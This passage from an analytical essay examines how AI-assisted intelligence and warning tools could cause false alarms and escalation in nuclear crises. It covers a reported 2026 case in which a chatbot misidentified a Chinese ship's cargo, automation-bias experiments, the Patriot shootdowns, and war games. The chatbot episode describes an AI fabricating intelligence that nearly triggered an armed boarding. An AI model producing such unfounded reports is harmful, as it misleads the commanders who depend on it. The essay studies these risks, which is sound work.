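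The comparison fails in several ways, though. RYAN's observers were human agents who chose what to report, while a satellite photographs a garrison whether or not anyone expects a war. The KGB's model used weights that experts had picked, while an image classifier learns patterns from labelled pictures. The classifier's errors are also much easier to measure. The KGB had no practical way to find out how often its London office reported signs it did not believe. RYAN is therefore poor evidence about how accurate modern detectors are, but better evidence about what can happen after detection, when officials who already fear an attack interpret the signs.

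### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

Language models can do some of the work that RYAN left to people, such as combining sources, drawing conclusions and writing reports. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report produced this way almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) disclosed the episode on CNN that September, citing four anonymous sources.

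An analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific, a headquarters in Hawaii, asked a chatbot about intelligence on the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it across the military.

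Commanders planned to intercept the ship. Two of the sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board it, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called the operation off. Lillis and Cohen could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

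The error came from a language model. It did not involve computer vision, anomaly detection or any part of a nuclear warning system, and nobody thought the ship was about to attack. But it shows how a fused assessment can gain credibility on its way to commanders. A reader of the finished report would have seen a familiar format and references to more than one kind of intelligence, but no obvious sign that a chatbot had made the crucial link between them. Someone reading a record of sources, like the one the Pentagon wants from its planned fusion software, might have found the problem earlier.

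An ordinary check caught the mistake when people went back to the underlying intelligence before acting. The check came very late, and the published account doesn't explain what prompted it, so it is hard to know whether it was a routine step or luck. The officials had time for it because a ship takes hours or days to reach its destination. But in Blair's timeline for a missile attack, officers have about three minutes to judge the satellite data.

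One of the sources said the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, goes further and argues that the episode could have led to human extinction. That would have required a long series of further decisions in Washington and Beijing, any of which could have ended the crisis. American intelligence made a similar mistake without a chatbot in 1993, when the United States wrongly accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The United States shadowed the ship for weeks, until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found no such ingredients. The dispute angered China but led to no fighting. Still, armed troops boarding a ship by force during a regional war would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection in port.

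It is also unclear how unusual the error was. One source told Lillis and Cohen that AI tools had made up similar information elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Others described pressure to produce reports faster, and said that young analysts were especially likely to trust the tools uncritically, an example of automation bias. Different parts of the government use different tools, with no common standard for verifying their output. But without a count of all AI-assisted reports, outsiders cannot tell whether these tools make more mistakes than people do.

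Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, gave no immediate reply when asked about the episode, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), which is an article in the state-run Global Times and not a Chinese government statement, reports how Chinese analysts reacted. One of them warned of the risks of putting speed ahead of verification.

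Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that they wanted the investigators to have unrestricted access and to look for other failures the public had not heard about. The senators relied on press reports and did not independently establish what had happened.

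Their letter also mentioned an American strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to Agahi. According to Military Times, people briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that did not show the school. The findings made public so far do not establish what part AI played. The senators cited press reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on the old data. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites unnamed former officials and others familiar with the campaign, who said that people were responsible.

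## Experiments on people who receive machine warnings

Officials caught the chatbot's mistake about the Chinese ship in time. Governments that promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons rely on people to catch such errors routinely. Experiments suggest that people catch some software errors but are much worse at noticing what the software has missed, and may check less carefully as it gets more accurate.

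Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. It can lead an operator to act on a false alarm that a closer look would have exposed, or to overlook a real threat because the software gave no warning. Horowitz and colleagues warned that people using automated early warning might rely on it instead of their own judgement in a crisis.

The opposite problem is neglect, in which people stop responding to a system that has often been wrong. Brown worried about this after the false alarms of 1980. Neglect can look like good judgement for a long time. With Northrop's filter, an operator who dismissed every remaining track without looking would be right 240 times out of 241.

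### Searching images with an imperfect aid

Some of the experiments closest to nuclear early warning come from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) showed volunteers pictures of ten letter-like shapes on a cloudy background and asked whether any shape was a perfect T, rather than a T with an off-centre crossbar. Each person saw 120 pictures, 60% of which contained a perfect T. In most of the experiments, a blue box marked the shape that a machine-learning program had supposedly identified. The researchers placed the boxes themselves to control the errors, and told the volunteers that the boxes might be wrong.

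Without boxes, 37 people gave the right answer for 80% of the pictures and found about 74% of the Ts. In the second experiment, 208 people used aids that were between 50% and 95% accurate.

| Accuracy of the aid | Pictures people judged correctly | False marks they rejected | Ts they found after the aid missed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 91% | 94% | 66% |
| 80% | 93% | 97% | 67% |
| 90% | 96% | 89% | 52% |

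Even an aid that was right only half the time raised people's accuracy to 87%. When the aid was right, they almost always agreed with it. When it was wrong, the type of error mattered a great deal. People could easily check a false mark by looking inside the box, but to find a T that the aid had missed, they had to search the whole picture, and many didn't search carefully.

With the 90%-accurate aid, people found only 52% of the Ts it missed, compared with 74% for people with no aid. The true drop may be larger, because the second experiment used workers with better records, who would probably have found more than 74% on their own. But each of them saw only four pictures in which the aid missed a T, so the 52% is imprecise. The effect of the aid's accuracy was also less clear in the later experiments.

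Suppose a classifier misses 10% of the launchers at a garrison. If an analyst found 74% of those, the same rate as when working alone, 2.6% of all the launchers would go undetected. If the analyst found only 52% of them, 4.8% would go undetected. Like two sensors with a common fault, the person and the software are not independent checks. The combination is still much better than the analyst alone, who would miss 26%.

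The third experiment, with 587 people, varied the mix of errors. When a 90% accurate aid made mostly false marks, people rejected 89% of them and found 44% of the Ts it missed. When the aid's errors were mostly misses, people rejected only 50% of the false marks and found 26% of the missed Ts. Occasional false marks may keep people alert, although this benefit did not appear with a 70% accurate aid, which made many more false marks. In older research that Matzen and colleagues review, people complied less with systems that raised many false alarms, and having to check every alert slowed their other work.

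The averages also hide large differences between people. In the groups whose aid made only false marks, most people rejected nearly all of them, but five people in the group with the 70% accurate aid and 11 in the group with the 90% accurate aid accepted nearly all. If watch officers vary as much, whether a false alarm is accepted could depend on who is on duty.

### Experts and novices

An earlier Sandia paper, *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, used a more realistic task. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues asked people to find a type of cooling tower common at nuclear power stations in photographs that also showed chimneys and windmills. Online volunteers did worse when an 80% accurate aid was wrong than when they had no aid. Specialists in nuclear fuel did no worse when the aid was wrong and better when it was right. This is encouraging for trained analysts, but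 Sandia tested only a few specialists, on objects they already knew well. Gastelum and colleagues expect experts to behave more like novices when they have to judge unfamiliar equipment, such as a new type of missile launcher.

They recommend setting detection thresholds to produce more false marks and fewer misses, because people catch false marks more easily than misses. This makes sense in their field, nuclear safeguards, where inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons and can ask a colleague about a doubtful mark. The argument is weaker for false alarms about what a movement means, because an analyst cannot catch these by looking at the image again.

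### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

The largest experiment in a military setting, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), had 9,000 participants, about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings. After five practice rounds, they had ten timed rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still being tested.

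People changed their answers 23% of the time after receiving advice. Telling them that the AI had been extensively tested raised this rate by only about 1.7 percentage points. Experience with AI had a larger effect. People with the least background in AI switched about 20% of the time after AI advice, those with a moderate background 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, while those who know more learn its limits.

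Switching is a poor measure of bias, however, because it is the right response to good advice. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, or 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they had good reason to accept advice from a source that might be more accurate. The share of changed answers that were improvements is more useful evidence. Among people who had done poorly in practice, that share rose from about 50% for those with little AI background to nearly 70% for those with the most.

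### Army cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They call the results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

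In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer about 8% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with about 18% for the comparison group. Both figures are adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source of the advice as extensively tested, while the comparison group hardly reacted to the description. It is sensible to use such information if it is true.

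Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they interpret as distrust of algorithms. They describe these trials as cases in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but the numbers suggest otherwise. The comparison group had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in about 45% of rounds, so the total number of rounds with AI advice should be about

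702 × 5 × 0.45 ≈ 1,580

The analysis contains 1,592 trials, which would be nearly all of them, including those where the AI agreed with the participant. The 45% therefore probably includes many people who kept a correct answer that the AI had confirmed.

The same problem would make wrong advice look less persuasive than it was. In a choice between two answers, wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right. During practice, the comparison group was right 52% of the time and the cadets 77%. If each group was as accurate in the test as in practice, wrong advice changed about 35% of correct answers in the comparison group (18.2 / 0.52) and 11% among the cadets (8.3 / 0.77). The cadets' advantage would then be larger than in the published figures.

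Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that training caused the cadets' advantage. The cadets knew more about AI to begin with, and they took the test three years after the comparison group, when chatbots had become common. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". A study that randomly assigned officers to different training would provide much stronger evidence.

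### Warnings, confidence scores and explanations

Sandia's last two experiments, with 603 people, tested whether instructions could help. A general warning to look out for the program's errors raised the share of false marks people rejected from about 43% to 59%, and the share of missed Ts they found from about 26% to 37%, averaged over three levels of program accuracy. Telling people that the pictures without a T were the most important raised the share of missed Ts they found to about 42%, apparently because they searched the unmarked pictures for longer. Instructions are easy to give and seem worthwhile, but people still failed to find most of the missed Ts.

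*Warning people about the risk of AI error* also found that warnings helped, in a simulated medical task, but found no difference between false positives and false negatives. The researchers suggest that their participants, who were not doctors, may not have considered one type of error worse than the other. People in a command post would know that the two types of error have different consequences.

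The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. A warning display would therefore encourage officers to accept alerts if it let them accept with one click but required a written reason to reject.

The Pentagon wants confidence scores on its planned fused alerts, but the evidence that such scores help is mixed. Jones, Trumbo and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Impact of Algorithm Confidence Ratings on Human Decision Making*, found that random scores probably harmed performance in a visual search, while meaningful ones probably helped people stay accurate over time. But accurate scores were no more helpful than scores that were consistently too high or too low. People may have used the scores only to decide which images to check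 first, which works as long as the scores rank the images correctly. That would not be enough for a leader, who needs to know whether alerts marked 90% are right nine times out of ten.

Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that very simple or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that make users check the evidence themselves work better. In image analysis, for example, an analyst could count the launchers before seeing the software's count. This takes time, so it is better suited to analyzing images of a garrison than to assessing a missile track.

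People may find it harder to judge a machine's warning critically when it comes as fluent text than when it is a box on an image. Defense One (2026) reports that Wharton researchers found that people using language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong.

### When the real thing almost never happens

Even the best aid in the Sandia experiments made six errors in 120 pictures, and more than half of the pictures contained a T. An officer watching for a nuclear attack may never see one in a career. The officer can learn from years of duty how often the system raises false alarms (f in Bayes' rule), but almost nothing about the chance that it would report a real attack (d) or how its reports would look during one.

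People find it hard to judge an aid's reliability even when they see it work many times. Only 68 of the 208 people in the second Sandia experiment correctly estimated their aid's accuracy. In the group whose aid was right half the time, people who overestimated its accuracy responded correctly to 67% of its errors, compared with 85% for those who estimated it correctly. The overestimate may not have caused the mistakes, since a careless person would notice fewer of the aid's errors and so overestimate its accuracy.

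Knowing when a system fails may be more useful than knowing how often it fails. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* used a ship classifier whose errors were unrelated to the ships' features, so users had no pattern to learn. Real classifiers often fail in patterns, for example at unfamiliar viewing angles. An analyst could learn to be suspicious in those conditions, but only if told which past detections had been wrong.

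A filter that removes obvious errors changes what operators experience. Suppose that of 1,000 false tracks, 900 are obvious and 100 look like missiles. Without a filter, an operator correctly dismisses 99.9% of the obvious ones and 95% of the difficult ones, and so releases 5.9 false reports on average. A filter then removes 800 of the obvious tracks. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| Situation | False tracks the operator sees | Difficult tracks correctly dismissed | False reports released |
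|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 95% | 5.9 |
| Filter, operator equally careful | 200 | 95% | 5.1 |
| Filter, operator uses the extra time to check | 200 | 98% | 2.1 |
| Filter, operator trusts the remaining tracks more | 200 | 90% | 10.1 |

If the operator's behaviour doesn't change, removing 80% of the false tracks removes only about 14% of the false reports. The filter does harm if the operator assumes the remaining tracks are probably real. The Space Force's trial measured how many tracks the filter removed, which cannot show how operators will respond.

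### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. On the night of 22 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base. The battery's computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered many types from around the world. Investigators thought they should have been narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

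The Tornado carried equipment that should have identified it as friendly, but the equipment had failed, probably because it lost power. FlightGlobal reports that the Tornado's crew thought it was working normally. The Patriot crew had about 60 seconds to decide, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), and its training had stressed reacting quickly and firing early. The Register (2004) described the soldiers as inexperienced, "heavily reliant on technology" and short of equipment that could have helped them identify the aircraft. In the other shootdown, a Patriot killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*.

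The Tornado case fits the laboratory finding that people sometimes accept a machine's false mark. But unlike the Sandia volunteers, who could look inside the box, the Patriot crew could not see the aircraft, and the main independent check had failed without anyone noticing. The crew also had reason to believe the computer because a real anti-radiation missile would have been heading for the crew's own radar. An officer who expects a strike on the command post would be in a similar position.

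Automation bias is only part of the explanation. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had been following its rules for self-defence and that there was no single cause. Horowitz and Kahn also point to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Teaching individual soldiers to be sceptical would help little if their rules required them to fire on the basis of the computer's classification.

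People can also be wrong to overrule a machine. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. These accidents show that both errors can kill, but not how common either is, which would require counting the times crews overruled a wrong classification.

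### Low stakes and short sessions

Sandia paid its online volunteers two dollars each. The cadets could earn 0.1% of their course marks and typically finished in 12 minutes. None of the volunteers or cadets had been awake all night or thought a mistake could kill anyone. Higher stakes could make officers check more carefully, and Horowitz and Kahn note earlier research in which people became more wary of algorithms as the stakes rose. Fear and lack of time could make officers check less carefully. The *Vincennes* and Patriot crews made opposite mistakes under real pressure.

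The volunteers also worked alone, while a warning centre has a team, direct sensor displays and other command posts to call. Colleagues may catch an error that one person misses, as they did in 1979 and 1980, or they may reinforce it if everyone sees the same software's output. Testing this would require whole crews to work realistic shifts for weeks, with false alarms and simulated attacks inserted rarely and without notice. Militaries could run such tests, though they would have to keep the simulated attacks off the live warning network.

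In all these experiments the right answer was a physical fact, such as whether a T appeared in a picture. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, imagine a failure these tests could not reveal, in which a worried official mistakes a correctly detected exercise for preparations to attack.

None of the participants was a national leader facing an apparent nuclear attack, and a realistic experiment of that kind would be hard to run. A leader would probably never see the image or the track, only an assessment and a list of options. Slovic and Lin describe a survey of nearly 3,000 American adults about using nuclear weapons to end an imagined war with Iran. About 28% supported a strike expected to kill two million civilians when it was the only nuclear option. When they could also choose a strike expected to kill 100,000, only 5% supported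 the larger one, but total support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40%. This suggests that the options people are given can change their decision even when the information is accurate, although the survey did not involve a machine warning.

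## How a false warning could spread through a crisis

A false report of war preparations becomes dangerous when officials respond with a precaution the other side can see. The other government's satellites then detect a real rise in readiness. That government knows of no innocent reason for the rise and may take precautions of its own. The first government sees those and concludes that the original report was right.

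No publicly known crisis has started this way because of AI. The evidence comes from theory, a few Cold War alerts and war games.

### Two countries that watch each other

Imagine that Arland and Berland each keep 100 mobile launchers in garrisons, and each uses software to count how many of the other's have left. Neither plans to attack, but to be safe, each has a policy of keeping 1.2 launchers in the field for every one it believes the other has sent out. Arland's software then mistakes ten lorries for Berland's launchers. Every count after that is accurate.

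| Round | Berland launchers that Arland believes are out | Arland launchers out | Berland launchers out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| 2 | 24 | 29 | 35 |
| 3 | 45 | 54 | 65 |
| 4 | 75 | 90 | 100 |

If each country had sent out only one launcher for every two it saw, Arland would have sent out about seven in total and Berland about three. The movement eventually stops if the product of the two response ratios is less than 1, and keeps growing if it is more than 1. A restrained government can therefore offset a nervous neighbour. With ratios of 1.5 for Arland and 0.5 for Berland, the product is 0.75 and the movement stops, though only after 60 of Arland's launchers and 30 of Berland's have left.

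Finding the original mistake may not end the crisis. Suppose an analyst in Arland recognises the lorries after the first round. If the ratios are 0.5, all the launchers gradually return to base. But if they are 1.2, Berland now has 14 real launchers in the field, so Arland sends out 17, Berland responds with 21, and the crisis continues even though the error has been found.

Berland's response also looks like independent confirmation. Suppose Berland would disperse its launchers before 90% of attacks and in 1% of ordinary weeks. A dispersal would then multiply the odds of an attack by 90. But if Berland, with no attack planned, also disperses 60% of the time when it sees Arland do so, a dispersal that follows Arland's multiplies the odds by only 1.5. An anomaly detector with data only on Berland's forces cannot make this correction, because it has no record of Arland's dispersal.

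Several things could stop this chain of responses. Someone in Arland could look at the original image before any launcher moves, or telephone Berland. Arland could choose a precaution that Berland would not notice, such as calling officers back from leave. Less sensitive software would also help. If Berland's program ignored changes of fewer than 15 launchers, it would never have flagged Arland's first 12. Slow responses leave more time for these steps. Real governments also do not follow fixed ratios, and a leader can refuse to respond in any round.

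### Fear of being struck first

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling called the fear behind such a chain "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But either may shoot because the other might be about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same thing.

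Fear leads to an attack only if there is an advantage in going first. Suppose a government puts the harm from being struck first at 100, and the harm from striking first and suffering whatever retaliation remains at 90. It would gain by striking only if it thought an attack on it was more than 90% likely. If its sensors could find most of the enemy's launchers, retaliation would be weaker, and the harm from striking first might fall to 40. It would then gain by striking if it thought an attack was more than 40% likely. These numbers are invented and leave out every moral and political reason not to start a nuclear war. The same image software could therefore make a crisis worse in two ways. It could mistakenly raise the estimated chance of an attack, and it could make a first strike look more promising by correctly locating launchers.

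Paul Bracken, a political scientist, argued in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983) that American and Soviet warning and alert systems had in effect become one system, because each reacted to the other. He feared that alerts could ratchet upwards like the mobilisations of 1914, with each step defensible on its own. One of his examples is from a night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis, when American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there and the Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. Together these reports looked like the start of a Soviet intervention. By the usual account, the jets were a flock of swans, the fighters were a smaller escort for the Syrian president, the bomber had a mechanical fault and the fleet was on an exercise.

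In *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993), Blair argued that both superpowers leaned towards launching on warning more because their command posts and communications might not survive a first strike than because their missiles might not. If so, a country may feel that it must launch on warning even if its missiles are safe.

Sagan warned in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that an alert creates new ways for things to go wrong. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them before they left the ground. The fault would have mattered much less on an ordinary night, because the crews would have expected a drill.

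### The alert of October 1973

The Arab-Israeli war of 1973 led to the best-known case of one superpower raising its alert status after watching the other's forces. On 24 October the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Richard Nixon proposing a joint force to uphold a ceasefire and warning that the Soviet Union might otherwise act alone. American intelligence already had reports that Soviet airborne divisions were on alert. Soviet transport aircraft had stopped flying supplies to the Middle East, possibly because they were about to carry troops. That night Henry Kissinger and a few other officials, meeting without Nixon, raised American forces worldwide to DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of readiness.

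The pause in the flights resembles the empty garrison that an anomaly detector would flag, since officials had observed it accurately but had to guess what it meant. The alert also supports Sagan's argument. During the alert, mechanics repairing an alarm at a Michigan bomber base accidentally set it off, and crews started their engines.

But the 1973 case does not fit the rest of the chain well. Kissinger's group had a threatening letter and intelligence on troop movements, and the intervention they feared was conventional. They wanted Soviet leaders to notice the alert, whereas Arland would have preferred Berland not to notice its own. Most importantly, Soviet leaders did not match the alert, so in the terms of the invented example, their response ratio was close to zero. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who worked with the leadership during the war, recalled that the alert surprised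 the Politburo and that some members favoured mobilising troops, but Brezhnev chose not to respond.

Ten years later the Americans held back, when Perroots advised against matching the Soviet air alert during Able Archer 83. These two cases are mild evidence against Bracken's ratchet, since officials on both sides have noticed the other's alert and chosen not to match it. Two cases are far too few to show how often officials would do this, especially if the fighting were on their own borders.

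### Weapons and satellites with two jobs

A launcher on the road is harder to interpret if its missile could be either nuclear or conventional. Specialists call the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces "entanglement". Russian and Chinese teams working for Carnegie, a Washington think tank, distinguish three forms of it: weapons that can carry either kind of warhead, nuclear and conventional forces that share bases or support, and non-nuclear threats to nuclear command and warning systems.

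Russia's Iskander system fires short-range missiles with either nuclear or conventional warheads, as Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer note in a June 2025 paper for SIPRI. A classifier could identify every Iskander launcher correctly and still be unable to tell which type of warhead it carried. In a conventional war, both sides would have good reasons to move such launchers, so a detector trained in peacetime would raise many flags that correctly identified the vehicles but didn't help determine whether either side intended to use nuclear weapons.

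Warning systems have the same ambiguity. *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a 2020 CSIS study by Hersman, Younis and colleagues, reports that American early-warning satellites served only to detect nuclear missile launches until the mid-1980s, but now also support conventional operations. Some Chinese experts have argued that in a conventional war with the United States, China should consider acting against these satellites so that its conventional missiles could get through to regional targets. Washington might take this as an attempt to blind it before a nuclear strike. Under the NORAD practice Blair described, an unexplained sensor outage in a crisis could count as a sign of attack.

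Russia, too, might misread an American strike on its early-warning radars. James Acton, in a study for Carnegie (2018), points out that these radars also track objects in space and so could help Russia attack satellites. The United States might strike them for that reason alone, and Russia might conclude that its nuclear forces were next.

There is some evidence that governments can tolerate such attacks. Chernavskikh and Palayer write that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. However, Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to follow up with. The same damage from an American missile would look much more like the first stage of a disarming strike.

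Surveillance can also cause the movements it is meant to detect. Whether software can find hidden launchers is disputed, but a government's belief that it can is enough to cause this effect. Hersman and colleagues describe a country that moves its nuclear weapons because it has learned that a rival is watching them. The move is defensive, but the rival may be tempted to strike before the weapons are gone. A country that doubts its weapons are safe in their garrisons therefore has a reason to disperse them early in a crisis, and early dispersal is one of the main signs that the other side's software is used to detect.

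Dispersal is probably most dangerous while it is under way. Once the launchers are well hidden, their owner has less reason to fear losing them and can wait. Hiding them helps only if the crews can stay in the field, because bringing tired crews and worn vehicles back to a watched garrison during a crisis would expose them again.

### What people did in workshops and war games

Chernavskikh and Palayer's paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. They mainly distinguish predictions that follow from physics, such as where a missile will land, from predictions of what people intend, which they expect AI to handle much less well. That September, SIPRI held a follow-up workshop in Stockholm, where its researchers led diplomats and experts, including some from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, through three scenarios. The announcement describes the format but gives no findings. In a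 later SIPRI paper, *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Wan (2026) still describes the risks from the growing interaction of nuclear and non-nuclear forces as poorly explored in national policy.

More than 60 participants at an earlier workshop in Washington discussed four imaginary futures. The scenario booklet, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025), includes questions for them about false positives in strategic warning. But the scenarios already assume answers. In one, Russia, Pakistan and North Korea have rushed AI into their nuclear systems, some of which have already raised false alarms. In another, machine learning has reduced false alarms under international rules. Such exercises can help identify questions, but they cannot show which future is more likely.

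The CSIS project on situational awareness ran eight exercises in 2019 with nearly 150 people, some of them former senior officials. One scenario was a crisis over Taiwan, and the other was the start of a war in Korea. A technical team proposed ways of gathering information, and a policy team playing senior American officials voted on each proposal.

| Proposal | Approved, Taiwan | Approved, Korea |
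|---|---|---|
| AI analysis software | 5 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Small satellites | 6 of 8 | 6 of 6 |
| Uncrewed aircraft | 15 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| Cyber espionage | 4 of 7 | 3 of 3 |

The policy teams were more cautious than the technical teams expected. They worried that the other side would see intrusive surveillance as preparation for an attack, and usually kept aircraft out of its airspace. They approved AI software more readily, though some insisted on testing it before a crisis, possibly because software running on American computers does not enter another country's territory. That makes it less provocative but does not prevent a false alarm at home. The published account has much more on provoking the enemy than on being misled by one's own tools.

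*Under the Nuclear Shadow* says that the exercises were not designed to produce replicable data. Recent news may also have influenced the votes. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, one group decided to send crewed aircraft into the disputed area before risking uncrewed ones.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a more controlled test from 2023. Its 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, led a fictional nuclear power through three rounds of a crisis. Researchers randomly assigned them to two groups, only one of which knew how far the rival had adopted AI. The rival's moves followed a script that escalated to strikes on satellites and warning radars. The groups did not differ significantly in the average severity of their first responses or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was.

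With about 15 people in each group, this is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. Even if 30% of one group and 60% of the other truly favoured some response, a test that small would miss the difference more often than not. The groups did differ in the first round, when the informed group chose the mildest type of action ten times and the uninformed group four times, and in the last round, when the uninformed group's conventional attacks were significantly more aggressive. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the game tested the effect of knowing about the rival's AI, not the effect of the rival having it.

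The players' discussions are more relevant to false warnings than the statistics are. The players realised that the rival's automated warning system might misclassify extra surveillance as preparation for war, but they sent the surveillance anyway to find out what the rival was doing. Experienced people therefore knowingly accepted the risk at the second link of the chain. Because the rival was a script, it could not misclassify anything, so the players never found out whether the risk was worth taking.

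*Human vs. Machine* (2024) describes a larger game in which 214 people in 48 teams played through a crisis between the United States and China. The game varied the accuracy of an AI-enabled weapon and the training of its crew, so it too is only indirectly about warning. None of these games tested the chain by giving players a false AI warning and letting a live opponent react to what they did.

Even that experiment would be weak evidence about leaders. Players know that nobody will die, and most of the CSIS players were American. *Wargames as Data* (2023) explains that designers have to trade realism and engagement against clean results. Using invented countries keeps players' opinions of real ones from affecting the results, but makes the crisis less realistic. In one-sided games, players' actions lose most of their consequences. Rautenbach (2025) still argues in *Play to prevent* for many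 more controlled games, because much of what is treated as knowledge about AI and nuclear crises rests on theory and historical analogy.

### The case that better warning calms

Hersman and colleagues write that for most of the nuclear age, better warning seemed good for stability and nearly free of risk. It lets a government tell real attacks from false alarms and gives it longer to decide, so the government feels less pressure to use its weapons before losing them. Cold War sensors also worked from a distance and gave little help to anyone planning a first strike. Much of this argument still holds.

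If Arland's software had also counted the launchers in Berland's garrisons and found all 100 there, an analyst would have known that the ten vehicles on the road were something else, and the chain would never have started. Better information also eased fears during the Cold War. In the late 1950s, many Americans feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. Early spy satellites helped American intelligence cut its estimate in 1961 to between 10 and 25 launchers, which removed much of the reason to fear a surprise attack.

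Good surveillance can be reassuring because the absence of preparations is also evidence. Suppose software would report a dispersal before 90% of attacks and in 10% of ordinary weeks. A week with no report then divides the odds of an attack by nine. If the software would report a dispersal before only half of attacks, a quiet week would divide the odds by 1.8. A developer who suppressed false alarms by accepting many more misses would therefore also make quiet weeks less reassuring.

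CSIS adds that software may be less likely than people to predict war. Wars are rare, so a program trained on the historical record should classify extra surveillance flights as routine. This reasoning holds if the training data reflect how rare wars are, but not if developers trained the program on equal numbers of wars and harmless events.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that crises can end peacefully despite strong pressure to escalate if the means of calming them are strong enough. It rates AI as somewhat likely to raise the probability of a great-power war on balance, but says that better warning and communication tools could offset or even reverse AI's damage to de-escalation if governments deploy them in time.

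### When each effect should win

Better warning should mainly calm a crisis when a government's forces can survive a first strike, because the government can then use the extra information to check and wait. It also helps if the surveillance is done from a distance and the usual response to an alert is to look again. Better warning should mainly cause alarm when forces are small and vulnerable, when standing orders require visible movements after an alert, or when the surveillance itself would help a rival target the launchers. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect large and varied arsenals to remain fairly secure against AI-assisted targeting, but think smaller ones such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea may become more vulnerable. They also see more danger in countries that can launch within minutes than in those that store warheads apart from their launchers.

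South Asia tests these conditions because India and Pakistan are neighbours. Islamabad is about 680 km from Delhi. Ignoring air resistance and the time the engine burns, a ballistic missile on the most efficient path would cover that distance in about

√(2 × 680,000 / 9.8) ≈ 373 seconds

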